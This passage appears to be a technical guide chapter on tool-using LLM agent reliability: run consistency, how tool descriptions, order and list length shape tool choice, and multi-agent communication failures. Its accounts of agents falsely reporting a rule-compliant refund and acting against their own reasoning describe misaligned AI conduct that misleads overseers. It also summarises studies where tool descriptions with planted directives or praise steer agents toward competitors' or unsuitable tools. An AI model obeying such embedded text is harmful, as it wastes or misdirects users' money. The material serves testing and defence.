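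His tool-sequence similarity is the edit-distance score described above, applied to the names of the tools. Argument consistency compares the two runs step by step. At each step, it divides the number of argument values that the calls share by the number of distinct values in both calls together, and then averages the results. Here are two runs of the refund agent:

| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 | Shared / distinct |
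|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `look_up_order`: order 4417 | `look_up_order`: order 4417 | 1/1 |
| 2 | `check_policy`: headphones, faulty | `check_policy`: audio, faulty | 1/3 |
| 3 | `issue_refund`: order 4417, 80 euros | `issue_refund`: order 4417, 80 euros | 2/2 |

The tool-sequence similarity is 1, because the names match at every step. The argument consistency is (1 + 1/3 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.78.

Across all models and tasks, Yagubyan found an average tool-sequence similarity of 0.87 and an average argument consistency of 0.69. Agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order but varied search terms, date formats and the wording of messages. Fewer than 5% of pairs had identical final text.

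Part of the gap between 0.87 and 0.69 arises because the second score, argument consistency, compares calls by position. If a third run skipped `check_policy` and went straight to the refund, its tool-sequence similarity to Run 1 would be 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. Step 2 would then pair a policy check with a refund, which have no arguments in common, so argument consistency would drop to (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 even though the refund call is identical in both runs. Yagubyan lists this among the study's limitations.

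Ambiguous requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", produced more variation. Argument consistency was 0.52 for these requests and 0.72 for clearer tasks, while tool-sequence similarity was 0.79 and 0.89 respectively. Yagubyan concludes that developers gain more from clarifying tasks than from switching models, but the data don't support that ranking. He compares two statistics with different scales, and on a common scale ambiguity and choice of model each explain about 8% of the variation in arguments. The models also differed clearly in tool-sequence similarity, which was 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B and at least 0.87 for every other model. Clearer requests went with more consistent behaviour, but the study had only four ambiguous tasks.

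Consistency in the sequence of tool calls was also linked to correctness. Yagubyan split the combinations of model and task into two groups by tool-sequence similarity. The more consistent group was correct in 90% of runs and the less consistent group in 61%. Consistency in the arguments passed to tools had no significant link to correctness, and he calls variation in arguments benign.

Both results depend partly on how he graded the runs. A run could count as correct only if the agent had called every required tool, so an agent that sometimes skipped one scored lower on both consistency and correctness. The grading checked only key arguments, and often accepted any text that contained an expected word. That is reasonable for the body of an email, but it can't show that differences in arguments are harmless in general, because two runs can call the same tools while one refunds 80 euros and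 the other 800.

### Do runs diverge early?

Yagubyan reports that 60% of divergences began in the first two steps, and recommends comparing only the first two calls with a reference run. But his runs were short, averaging 1.9 calls on easy tasks and 3.0 on hard ones. In a run of three calls, the first two steps would account for 67% of divergences if each step were equally likely to be the first to differ. If a run could also differ by adding a fourth call, they would account for 50%. The reported 60% lies between these figures, so it doesn't show that runs are more likely to diverge at early steps than at later ones. Checking only the first two calls would also miss the other 40% of divergences.

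Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, studied agents that answered questions by searching for documents and reading them. Four models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B) answered 200 questions ten times each at temperature 0.7, for 8,000 runs in total. Over ten runs of the same question, the agents took on average between 2.3 and 4.2 different sequences of actions.

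Overall, runs had diverged by step 2 on only 18.8% of questions. The figure was 50.5% for Llama but 4 to 6% for Claude and GPT-5, so early divergence seems to occur mainly in Llama. These numbers are uncertain because Mehta also reports that pairs of Claude's runs agreed only 74% of the time at step 2, which is hard to reconcile with 4 to 6% unless the two figures measure different things.

Agreement at step 2 also predicted success poorly. Mehta measured this with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen failure looks less consistent than a randomly chosen success. The result was 0.49 to 0.60, where guessing gives 0.5. Bjarnason and colleagues provide better evidence for early divergence because they traced much longer coding runs, but they compared tokens, not tool calls.

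### One search term, two diagnoses

Search terms can matter a great deal when an agent doesn't know where to look, even though they are the kind of argument that Yagubyan found to vary harmlessly. In *DISTDEBUG-BENCH*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 120 real bugs from distributed systems (programs that run across many machines). The agent received the bug report and the code, and had to name the blocks of code that caused the failure. Each model had three attempts per bug.

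The main score, block coverage, is the share of the faulty blocks that the agent found. The researchers call a bug flaky if block coverage varied by more than 20 percentage points across the attempts:

| Model | Average block coverage | Flaky bugs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.8% | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2% | 30% |
| o4-mini | 42.1% | 28% |

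Here the strongest model was also the most consistent, so Rabanser and colleagues' finding that smaller models tend to be more consistent doesn't hold in general.

In two attempts to find a bug in ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers, the model Hunyuan3 searched the same log files. In one attempt, it searched for messages about how the servers elect a leader, which led it to wrongly blame the code that manages connections. In the other, it searched for errors and exceptions, opened the code that receives messages, and found the fault. On another ZooKeeper bug, GPT-5.3-Codex began both attempts with similar searches for code that retains the database, but it also searched for the shutdown code, where the fault was, in only one of them.

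Jiang and colleagues conclude that differences in tool calls are a core reason for unstable diagnoses. The two cases are plausible examples, but they don't show that the different tool calls caused the different diagnoses. The model may have searched for election messages because it was already likely to name the election as the cause. To find out whether the search affects the diagnosis, an experimenter would have to change only the search in a recorded run and let the agent continue from there.

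Most differences between commands did no harm. For each of three GPT models, the first five commands differed between attempts on all 120 bugs, yet only 19 to 25 bugs were flaky. The first source file the agent opened differed on 27 to 32 bugs, which is much closer to the number of flaky bugs, but the researchers don't report whether these were the same bugs.

GPT-5.5 was also flaky more often when the bug report had less information about where the fault was. It was flaky on 12 of the 42 bugs whose reports had neither a stack trace (a list of the functions running at the time of the crash) nor the name of the faulty code. It was flaky on 2 of the 16 bugs whose reports had no stack trace but named the exact method at fault.

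### When variation matters

Variation is harmless if every run reaches an acceptable result and completes each required step before the actions that depend on it. Swapping two look-ups is therefore harmless, but moving the policy check to after the refund is not. Whether a difference in an argument matters depends on the tool. A contact search may treat "Alice" and "alice" as the same name, while a payment tool treats 80 and 800 as different amounts, so developers can't apply one similarity threshold to every call.

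Variation between runs can help if somebody can check the results. When agents took four or more different paths on Mehta's hardest questions, at least one run found the right answer in 39% of cases.

Usually nobody knows the right answer while the agent is working, and then variation is useful as a warning. Mehta compared questions on which an agent took at most two different paths in ten runs with those on which it took at least four:

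| Model | Correct, at most two paths | Correct, four or more paths | Gap on easy questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 16.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 6.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | −0.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 11.2 points |

The last column shows how much of the gap comes from question difficulty. Hard questions make an agent search more and fail more often. Among the 132 questions that the four models usually got right, the gap was much smaller, and it disappeared for Claude.

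This doesn't matter much to a developer who wants to flag doubtful answers, because a sign of difficulty still indicates that the agent is likely to fail. It does matter to a developer who hopes to improve accuracy by making the agent more consistent. In a small test with 20 questions, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the average number of paths from 1.7 to 1.0 for Claude and from 2.2 to 1.0 for Gemini, but accuracy stayed at 85% for Claude and 75% for Gemini.

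Disagreement between runs predicted failure moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78 for the best measure on each model. In a separate comparison on 100 questions, disagreement predicted failure better than the agent's stated confidence, which was little better than guessing.

Mehta also tested running the agent three times and answering only if all three answers agreed. With Claude, this raised accuracy from 81.5% to 87.8%, but the agent answered only 62% of the questions. Out of every 100 questions, it withheld about 11 wrong answers and 27 right ones. That may be a good trade for a shop whose staff can take over the unanswered questions, but a poor one if nobody is available. With Gemini, accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

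Agreement between runs can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. Depending on the model, 5.5% to 10% of questions had at most two paths and a wrong majority answer. Mehta attributes 61% of Claude's errors to such cases, compared with 25% of Llama's. The automatic grading marked some of these answers wrong when they were right, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the reference had "Pasek & Paul". On the hardest questions, these grading mistakes explained about 30% of the apparent errors, and the rest were wrong answers that the agent gave consistently.

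## How tool descriptions, order and number affect tool choice

The agent had the same tools in all the repeated runs in the last section. When a developer adds a tool, rewords a description or reorders the list, the prompt changes. The agent may choose a different tool for the same request, even though every existing tool works as before.

This can happen because the model chooses tools by reading text about them, without seeing their code. According to *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model may call no tool at all if the right tool's description is too vague, or it may call another tool whose description seems to fit the request better.

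The Model Context Protocol places few limits on what developers write in a tool description. Wang and colleagues studied 10,831 MCP servers and found parameters with wrongly described meanings on 3,449 of them, about a third. On 3,093 servers, a description of what a tool returns was missing. The researchers attribute this to developers writing the code first and the description last.

The researchers also altered descriptions to test how each kind of defect affected selection. Stating clearly what a tool is for had the largest effect (11.6%), followed by accuracy (8.8%). The accuracy effect must come from the text itself, since the model can't compare the description with the code. An inaccurate description may, for example, contradict the name of a parameter. When equivalent servers competed, the model chose a server with a description that met the researchers' standard 72% of the time,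 compared with the 20% expected by chance.

### Descriptions and praise

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how small edits to a tool's description affect which tool a model chooses. They took requests from a function-calling benchmark, each with the one tool needed to answer it, and gave the model a second copy of that tool with an edited description. The two tools otherwise differed only in a number at the end of their names. The researchers ran every request with the tools in both orders.

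One edit added a sentence to the copy's description calling it the most effective function for the purpose and telling the model to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Combining several edits raised the ratio above 11 to 1. Even claiming that the tool was actively maintained gave a ratio of 4 to 1. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B responded just as strongly to the first edit but much less to the maintenance claim. Both models are now old.

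These preferences did not reduce accuracy, because the two tools did the same thing, but the model could call both. When the researchers added "Developed by Google." to the copy's description, GPT-4.1 used the copy correctly in 66.7% of cases and the original in 46.5%, and solved 78.9% of cases overall. It must therefore have called both tools in 34.3% of cases (66.7 + 46.5 − 78.9). The second call is merely wasteful when the tools fetch a weather forecast, but it could pay a customer twice if they issue refunds.

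*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested edits that added only praise to tool listings. A script checked that the added phrases contained no numbers, units or words about capabilities. Two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, chose between two listings at temperature zero. Adding four kinds of praise together (superlatives, popularity, endorsements and promises of good results) raised the share of trials in which the model chose the praised tool from 53% to 96% for nano and from 47% to 90% for mini. The gains were smaller, at 35 and 31 percentage points, in subject areas that Wang had held back until the analysis was fixed. A checkable specification, such as a weather forecast's grid resolution, helped a tool about as much as a single superlative. A tool publisher could exploit this sensitivity to draw calls away from competitors.

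Praise can also lead an agent to a tool that can't do the job. In Wang's main tests, this happened when the praised tool had a numerical limit that was too low for the request, but never when it covered the wrong region or language. Praise raised nano's choice of tools with too low a limit from 16% to 51% of trials, and mini's from 0% to 21%. In one case, the agent had a 300 MB file and a choice between tools with limits of 5 MB and 2 GB. Nano chose the 5 MB tool in half the trials without praise and in 80% with it, though the different units may have made the limits harder to compare. Wang separated numerical limits from region and language limits only after seeing the data. Larger models may make fewer of these mistakes.

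### Parameter names and structure

Tools with the same name often have different parameters. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) reports 78 different sets of parameters among the 169 tools called `send_email` in its data. The researchers tested whether such differences affect a model's choice of tool before it makes any call. They asked five models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to do tasks such as sending an email or placing an order. In the main tests, every available tool could do the job, and the tools differed in only one respect: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the parameters.

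A tool's position in the list also matters, so Li and colleagues estimated both effects together with a conditional logit model. It has the same form as the softmax formula for tokens:

P(tool i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if tool i has the more common version of the name or parameters, or the fuller description, and 0 otherwise. β is the effect of having that version, and γᵢ is the effect of being in position i. If two tools are in equally good positions, the odds of choosing the one coded 1 over the one coded 0 are e^β to 1. Among the effects that differed clearly from zero, the median size was 3.82 for parameters and 1.48 for server names, which correspond to odds of about 46 to 1 and 4 to 1. A fuller description usually made a tool more likely to be chosen, while tool names rarely mattered.

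Renaming one parameter could change which tool the models chose. When the researchers renamed an email tool's parameter `to` as `recipient_id`, the models chose that tool over an otherwise identical one in only 1 to 10% of trials. With the name `receiver`, they chose it in 35 to 51%. The requests never contained the word "receiver", so matching words can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` looks like a field for an internal identifier, while the requests gave email addresses. A further test supports this explanation, because the models chose the `recipient_id` version in 40 to 50% of trials after the researchers added the same short description to the corresponding fields of both tools.

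Most models also favoured separate parameters over a single object containing all of them. When the task was to create an issue in a software project, they chose the separate version in at least 93% of trials with three tools. This test exaggerates the effect of grouping, because the grouped version accepted any fields and didn't list the ones it needed. In the order-placing task, both versions listed the same three fields, and one of the five models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, showed no clear preference.

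The wording of the request also affects tool choice. All five models favoured a tool with separate `owner` and `repo` fields over one with a single `repository` field when the request named the owner and the repository separately. When the request gave them as one path, such as "cedar-labs/web-dashboard", the preference weakened in four models and reversed in Qwen3.7-Plus.

In another test, only one of two email tools could send a copy to a second person. When the request asked for a copy, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second. But when that tool also used the parameter name `recipient_id`, three models chose it in only 53 to 67% of trials. In the remaining trials, they chose the tool that couldn't send a copy, which shows that a misleading parameter name can outweigh the user's stated requirement.

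### Which tool comes first

When two tools have no important differences, models often choose the first. In the order-placing task, Li and colleagues gave five models two tools that differed only in the name of the tool or server, and every model chose the first in 92 to 100% of trials. When the listings were identical, the two small OpenAI models Wang tested chose the first about 86% of the time. In Faghih and colleagues' test of identical tools, GPT-4.1 solved 81.0% of cases. It used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, sometimes using both, so it used only the second correctly in 0.8%.

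Position has less effect when the text gives the model a reason to choose one tool over the other. Nano's preference for the first tool listed disappeared when one of the tools didn't cover the region in the request. Li and colleagues also tested pairs of email tools that differed in all four respects at once. In those tests, position had a smaller effect than the parameter names for the four models with precise estimates.

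The two 2026 studies disagree about Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | Li and colleagues | Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's choice | First tool in every trial | Second tool in 79% of trials |
| Task | Placing an order | Several subject areas |
| Tool names | Realistic | Meaningless vendor names |
| Differences between tools | Name or description | Name only |
| Temperature | Provider's default | 0 |
| Could Claude decline to call a tool? | Yes | No |

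Temperature alone is unlikely to explain the reversal, because it doesn't change which option is most likely to be chosen. The task is a more plausible cause. In related trials by Wang, where one of the two descriptions contained sales language, Claude chose each slot about equally often in two of five subject areas. GPT-5.4-nano's preference also changed with the text. It favoured the first of two identical tools, but strongly favoured the second when one tool's description had praise next to a numerical limit that was too low.

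Neither study varied the task, names and call settings separately, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown. A developer can't assume that a model will favour the same slot in a new application, even if earlier tests of that model found a strong preference.

### How many tools to show

Every tool adds a definition to the prompt. *The 99% Success Paradox* (Repantis, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic in which the definitions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens, or about 950 each. The model processes these definitions on every pass, so an agent with all 58 tools would process about 220,000 tokens of them in a four-pass refund. Caching makes the repeats cheaper, but the definitions still take up space in the context window.

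A long list may also contain tools that the model confuses with each other. *The 99% Success Paradox* offers a mathematical argument for short lists, based on a measure called bits over random:

BoR = log₂(P_obs / P_rand)

P_obs is how often the list shown to the model includes a suitable tool, and P_rand is how often a random list of the same length would include one. If a system shows all 58 tools, both probabilities are 1 and the measure is 0, whether or not the model then chooses well, because the measure only rates how the list was put together. The researchers take the 0 as a sign that tool selection collapses, but they leave tests with agents to future work.

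Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, ran a more direct test with 370 tools. For each of 120 requests, a search program ranked the tools by how well their text matched the request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to choose one tool from the top of the ranking. The researchers compared fixed lists with lists whose length a small trained program adjusted to each request:

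| Tools shown | Right tool in the list | Right choice when in the list | Right choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Repantis and colleagues conclude from the third column that extra tools make the choice harder, but the success rates in that column are for different sets of requests. A short list contains the right tool mainly when the request is easy to match, so Claude's success rate with short lists leaves out many of the harder cases.

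The advantage of short lists looks much smaller when the results are split by difficulty. For the 78 requests where the search program ranked the right tool first, Claude chose correctly 96.2% of the time with the adjusted lists and 94.9% with the fixed list of five, a difference of one request. When the right tool ranked second to fifth, the adjusted lists included it 62.3% of the time, and Claude chose it in 76.8% of those cases. Claude therefore chose correctly for about 48% of these harder requests with the adjusted lists, compared with 60.9% with the fixed list.

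Some of Claude's errors may also have been harmless. The 370 tools included near-duplicates such as `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`, but the benchmark accepted only one tool for each request.

Tool choice isn't always the main obstacle. In *EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026), agents investigate natural disasters using files from many sources. Six general tools, for jobs such as finding files and running Python code, are enough for every task, although the software also offers 170 specialised operations. The researchers compared an agent's scores under several conditions with its score when a system preselected 20 candidate tools for it. Telling the agent which kinds of tool were useful raised its score by 2.2 points (95% confidence interval −3.6 to 7.3), while telling it which files were relevant raised the score by 14.7 points (5.5 to 24.7). Replacing the tools'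 names with meaningless ones lowered the score by 8.3 points, but the interval included zero.

### A second refund tool

These influences can combine when a developer adds a tool. Suppose the online shop connects its refund agent to its payment provider's MCP server, which offers a tool called `refund_payment`. Like the existing `issue_refund`, it takes an order number and an amount. The provider describes it as "the recommended way to refund a customer" but forgot to mention that the amount must be in cents.

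The agent has looked up order 4417, checked the policy and is about to pay. Treat each possible action as a single option with a score. `issue_refund` has a score of 3.0, and handing the case to the staff has a score of 0.5. The new tool scores 2.0 if it comes last in the list and 4.0 if it comes first. The difference of 2.0 is within the range that Li and colleagues found for position in their test of tools that differed in every respect. At temperature 1, the softmax formula gives these probabilities:

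| Action | Before the change | New tool last | New tool first |
|---|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund` | 92% | 69% | 26% |
| `refund_payment` | – | 25% | 72% |
| Hand over to staff | 8% | 6% | 2% |

`issue_refund` is unchanged, and its score is 3.0 in every column. Its probability falls because it now shares the total with a competing tool. The agent also hands over fewer cases, because the two refund tools together have a larger share of the probability than one did. In a real model, the added text could change the other scores too.

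If the agent calls `refund_payment` and enters 80 for the 80-euro headphones, the customer receives 80 cents. The call fits the schema, the payment goes through, and the agent reports a successful refund. At temperature zero, the agent would make this mistake every time if the new tool were listed first and never if it were listed last.

### Clearer descriptions and shorter lists

The simplest remedy is to remove the duplicate. If the shop needs `refund_payment` for some other purpose, the developer should state in both descriptions when to use each tool and give the unit of every amount. The `recipient_id` experiment is good evidence that a few words about a parameter can compensate for a misleading name. But descriptions don't fix every schema. When Li and colleagues added them to the fields inside a grouped object, some models chose that tool more often and others less.

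Developers who use outside tools can also remove sales language before the model receives it. Wang tested this on requests where only one tool had a high enough numerical limit and the other tool's description contained praise. With the praise included, nano chose the right tool in 49% of trials when the descriptions were ordinary prose and in 75% when the function, limit and praise were in separate fields. Without the praise, it chose the right tool in 84% of trials with ordinary prose and 88% with separate fields, so the separate fields helped mainly by weakening the effect of the praise. For mini, only removing the praise helped. A warning in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners reduced the preference for sales language in only one of five models.

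With hundreds of tools, a developer can have a search program retrieve a few for each request. This saves tokens, but the agent can't call a tool that the search has missed. In the test with Claude, a search that compared words included the right tool in 84.2% of requests when it retrieved five tools. In the main experiments by Repantis and colleagues, the same kind of search included it in only 90.8% even when it retrieved 50. Switching to a search based on embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers, helped more than lengthening the list. It included the right tool in 97.5% of requests with just five tools.

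Retrieval can also make an agent more sensitive to wording, because the customer's message affects which tools the model receives. A message containing "send back" might retrieve a tool for printing return labels but not `issue_refund`. The developer can reduce this risk by always including the few tools that most requests need, along with required checks such as `check_policy`. The original refund agent has only three tools, so it doesn't need retrieval.

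### Checks outside the model

Argument validation means that a program checks a call before running it and can reject one with a missing order number or an unknown field. If the calendar service in the study by Xu and colleagues had rejected the outdated field `attendees`, the agent would have received an error and could have corrected the call.

A check against the schema wouldn't catch the 80-cent refund, because 80 is a valid number of cents. To catch it, the program has to compare the call with other data, such as the price in the order record. It could stop any refund that differs from the price and ask staff to confirm it, though this would also delay legitimate partial refunds. Validation doesn't help when the arguments are correct but the agent should have called a different tool. None of the experiments in this section measured how many failures validation prevents.

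Testing with the tools in different orders can show whether a choice depends on position. The number of possible orders grows from six for three tools to more than 3.6 million for ten. Li and colleagues avoided testing them all by rotating the list so that each tool appeared in each position equally often, which takes only ten orders for ten tools. As with changes of wording, the developer also needs repeated runs in one order for comparison.

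Wang recommends that public tool directories randomise the order of their listings. Randomising would share calls more fairly among competing providers, but it would make a single agent less predictable and interfere with prompt caching. A developer who controls the list can shuffle it during testing and then keep one fixed order in production.

If the developer can plan a task's steps in advance, they can write the sequence into the harness. The program calls `look_up_order` and then `check_policy`, and offers the model `issue_refund` only if the policy allows a refund. The agent then can't skip the check, whatever the tools' descriptions or order. The model still has to interpret the customer's message, and if it mistakes faulty goods for unwanted ones, the program will apply the wrong rule.

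## How communication between agents fails

In the three-agent version of the refund system, the payments agent has only the information that the other agents or the harness pass on. Two kinds of fault can leave it misinformed. In a delivery fault, the software loses a message, sends it to the wrong agent or delivers messages out of order. In a content fault, the software delivers the message correctly, but the sender omits a fact or states a false one, or the receiver ignores or misreads the message. A programmer can usually fix a delivery fault permanently by changing the code. A content fault comes from a model's output, so it may appear in one run and not in the next.

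### Messages that the software loses or changes

Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, studied problems that developers reported on GitHub. They collected 22,848 closed reports from 21 projects, including AutoGen and CrewAI. A language model picked out 2,335 that seemed to concern multi-agent systems, and a manual review narrowed these to 944.

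| Type of report | Share of 944 |
|---|---|
| Orchestration and execution | 22.0% |
| Memory and state | 14.7% |
| Feature requests | 13.2% |
| Implementation | 10.6% |
| Tools | 9.2% |
| Integration | 6.7% |
| Communication | 2.6% |
| Ten other types | 21.0% |

The communication category has only 25 reports, but other categories also contain failed exchanges between agents. Orchestration includes 62 reports about coordination and handoffs. Memory includes 42 about lost context and 36 about agents that had different versions of the same data. Together, these four groups make up about 17% of all reports.

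In one case reported from the PraisonAI project, an agent received a handoff with no task. The software added the user's message to the chat history only after the model had processed the handoff tool, so the receiving agent got a history without the message. Rewording that agent's prompt wouldn't have helped, because the message needed to be added before the handoff.

Other messages arrived damaged. In Google's Agent Development Kit, events from agents running in parallel could interleave, and some agents' updates disappeared when the software merged them. The kit also sometimes labelled one agent's reply as user input, so other agents misinterpreted it.

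The percentages are rough. In two random samples, the researchers judged 11% and 20% of reports relevant, but the final set of 944 reports is only 4% of the collection, so the filtering may have discarded many relevant ones. The study also covers only what people report. A developer is likely to report a handoff that returns nothing, but may never notice that a summary lacks a date.

### How a missing date becomes a refund

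The three agents' wrong refund of a 75-day-old order is an example of a content fault. The triage agent's summary leaves out the purchase date, and neither of the other agents asks for it, though either could have. The policy agent doesn't ask because its own answer is correct without the date. The payments agent pays the refund and reports, "Refund paid under the 60-day rule," which the triage agent passes on to the customer.

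The error began as an omission, but by the final report it had become a false statement that somebody had applied the rule. Someone who reads only that report has no reason to suspect a problem.

Other faults could produce the same refund. A handoff filter might have deleted the date, or the payments agent might have received it and ignored it. Better instructions for the triage agent would help only if that agent had left the date out.

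*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar omission in a recorded run. An agent that handled a phone service didn't tell its supervisor the required username format. The supervisor didn't ask for it and repeatedly failed to log in, and the task failed.

### Fourteen ways to fail

That run is one of 1,642 in a dataset that Cemri and colleagues labelled with their taxonomy of failures, MAST. Six experts built the taxonomy by reading about 150 traces from five multi-agent systems, without a predefined list of failures, and grouping the failures they found. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them.

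Three annotators then labelled five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They did this three times with new traces. In the final rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 94% of labels and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.94 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.88. This is high, but the annotators had written the definitions together and labelled only 15 traces.

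An LLM judge, OpenAI's o1, labelled the full dataset. In a comparison with expert labels, it found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and 83% of the failures it marked matched theirs.

The table lists the 14 failure modes and their shares, with invented examples from the refund system.

| Group | Failure mode | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeys the task | 11.8% | Pays when the shop asked only for a recommendation |
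| | Disobeys its role | 1.5% | The policy agent closes the case itself |
| | Repeats steps | 15.7% | Looks up the same order three times |
| | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% | Asks about a fault the customer has already described |
| | Doesn't recognise when to stop | 12.4% | The agents keep discussing a refund after paying it |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | The triage agent greets the customer again and starts over |
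| | Doesn't ask for clarification | 6.8% | The payments agent pays without asking for the date |
| | Drifts from the task | 7.4% | The policy agent drafts a new returns policy |
| | Withholds information | 0.85% | The triage agent leaves out the date |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | The payments agent receives the date but disregards it |
| | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | Concludes that the order is too old, then pays |
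| Task verification | Stops too early | 6.2% | Closes the case before paying |
| | Checks incompletely or not at all | 8.2% | No agent compares the date with the limit |
| | Checks incorrectly | 9.1% | Accepts 75 days as within the 60-day limit |

The shares add up to 100%, so they are percentages of all recorded failures, not of runs. A single run can contain several failures, and one type of failure can occur in nearly every run. When the multi-agent system ChatDev used the small model CodeLlama-7b, for example, 97 of 100 runs repeated steps.

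The second group makes up about 32% of failures, but many of those have little to do with communication. An agent working alone can also act against its own reasoning, which is the largest item in the group, or drift from the task. Without these two failures, the group's share falls to about 12%. Withheld information is the rarest failure of all, though it may be hard to detect because a judge has to notice that something is missing.

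Cemri and colleagues consider withheld information especially harmful because it occurred almost exclusively in failed runs, but their evidence is thin. They compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and another system, MetaGPT. The percentages they report are consistent with 30 runs of each system, which would mean that withheld information occurred in only one failed run per system.

### New prompts and new structures

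If communication fails because of how developers organise the agents, organising them better should help even with the same model. Cemri and colleagues tested this on two systems. In one, AG2, agents solved maths problems from the GSM-Plus benchmark. The researchers first added a verification step to the prompt, then tried a new structure with a solver, a programmer and a verifier.

ChatDev imitates a software company whose agents have roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer. Some agents ended discussions before dealing with all the requirements, so revised prompts allowed only the senior agent to end a discussion. A revised structure sent work back for revision until the chief technology officer agent was satisfied or a limit was reached.

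| | AG2, GPT-4 | AG2, GPT-4o | ChatDev, 32 programs | ChatDev, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8% | 84.3% | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| New prompts | 89.8% | 89.0% | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| New structure | 85.5% | 88.8% | 40.6% | 91.5% |

The new structure brought the largest gain, 15.6 percentage points, but that is only five more programs out of 32, and some of the gain may be due to chance. On GSM-Plus, where the researchers repeated each test six times, the new structure gave no statistically significant improvement with GPT-4. ChatDev still failed on most of the 32 programs after both changes.

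The checks inside these systems were often superficial. ChatDev's reviewers approved a chess program that compiled but didn't follow the rules of chess. An agent told to review code thoroughly may still look only for compilation errors and unfinished comments.

Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone won't be enough and that developers need to improve how the agents are organised. The choice of model also had a large effect in their data. In ChatDev, replacing CodeLlama-7b with the larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reduced the number of runs in which an agent ignored another's input from 42 in 100 to 2, and the number that lost the conversation history from 46 to 1.

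### MAST after 2025

Most of the runs in MAST used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or other older models, so its failure frequencies are out of date. Later studies have reused its categories, but the two described here don't repeat the full count with the leading models of late 2026.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to runs by three newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. Incorrect checking distinguished the two groups most clearly. It occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful runs with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 83% of failed runs and 43% of successful runs with Kimi K2. This link is partly true by definition, since an agent that approves a wrong answer has checked it incorrectly. Repeated steps were common in both groups, occurring in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful runs with Gemini, and may be a normal part of exploration.

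MAST also doesn't fit every multi-agent system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that keep their data private and act for different people or organisations. Three MAST modes, including repeated steps, don't arise there because they require a shared process. Other behaviour that is classed as a failure in MAST can be correct in this setting. For example, a customer's agent negotiating with a shop's agent might rightly withhold the lowest refund the customer would accept.

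Comparisons between such studies need care because the labels depend on which judge assigns them. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that LLM judges disagreed about the causes of failure even when given the same inputs and definitions.

### Five handoffs

Suppose that a purchase date has to pass through five handoffs, and that each agent's summary keeps it with probability 0.95. The probability that it reaches the last agent is

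0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

About 23% of dates are lost before they reach the last agent, although each handoff looks reliable. If that agent needs three such facts and the losses are independent, it receives all three in only 0.77³ ≈ 46% of cases.

The calculation assumes that every handoff is equally reliable, that the losses are independent and that nobody can recover a lost fact. Independence is doubtful when all the agents use the same model. If that model always kept the same 95% of facts, all the losses would occur at the first handoff, and 95% of facts would survive all five.

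Checking changes the result more. Suppose that a check at each handoff notices a missing date in 80% of cases and restores it. The chance of a loss per handoff falls from 0.05 to 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, and the date survives with probability 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95. A single check of the same quality at the end does about as well:

1 − (1 − 0.77) × 0.2 ≈ 0.95

The final check has to come before the payment, and the checker needs access to the original order record. In the refund system, it would be simpler to pass on the order number and give the payments agent `look_up_order`, so that the agent could look up the date itself instead of relying on a summary.

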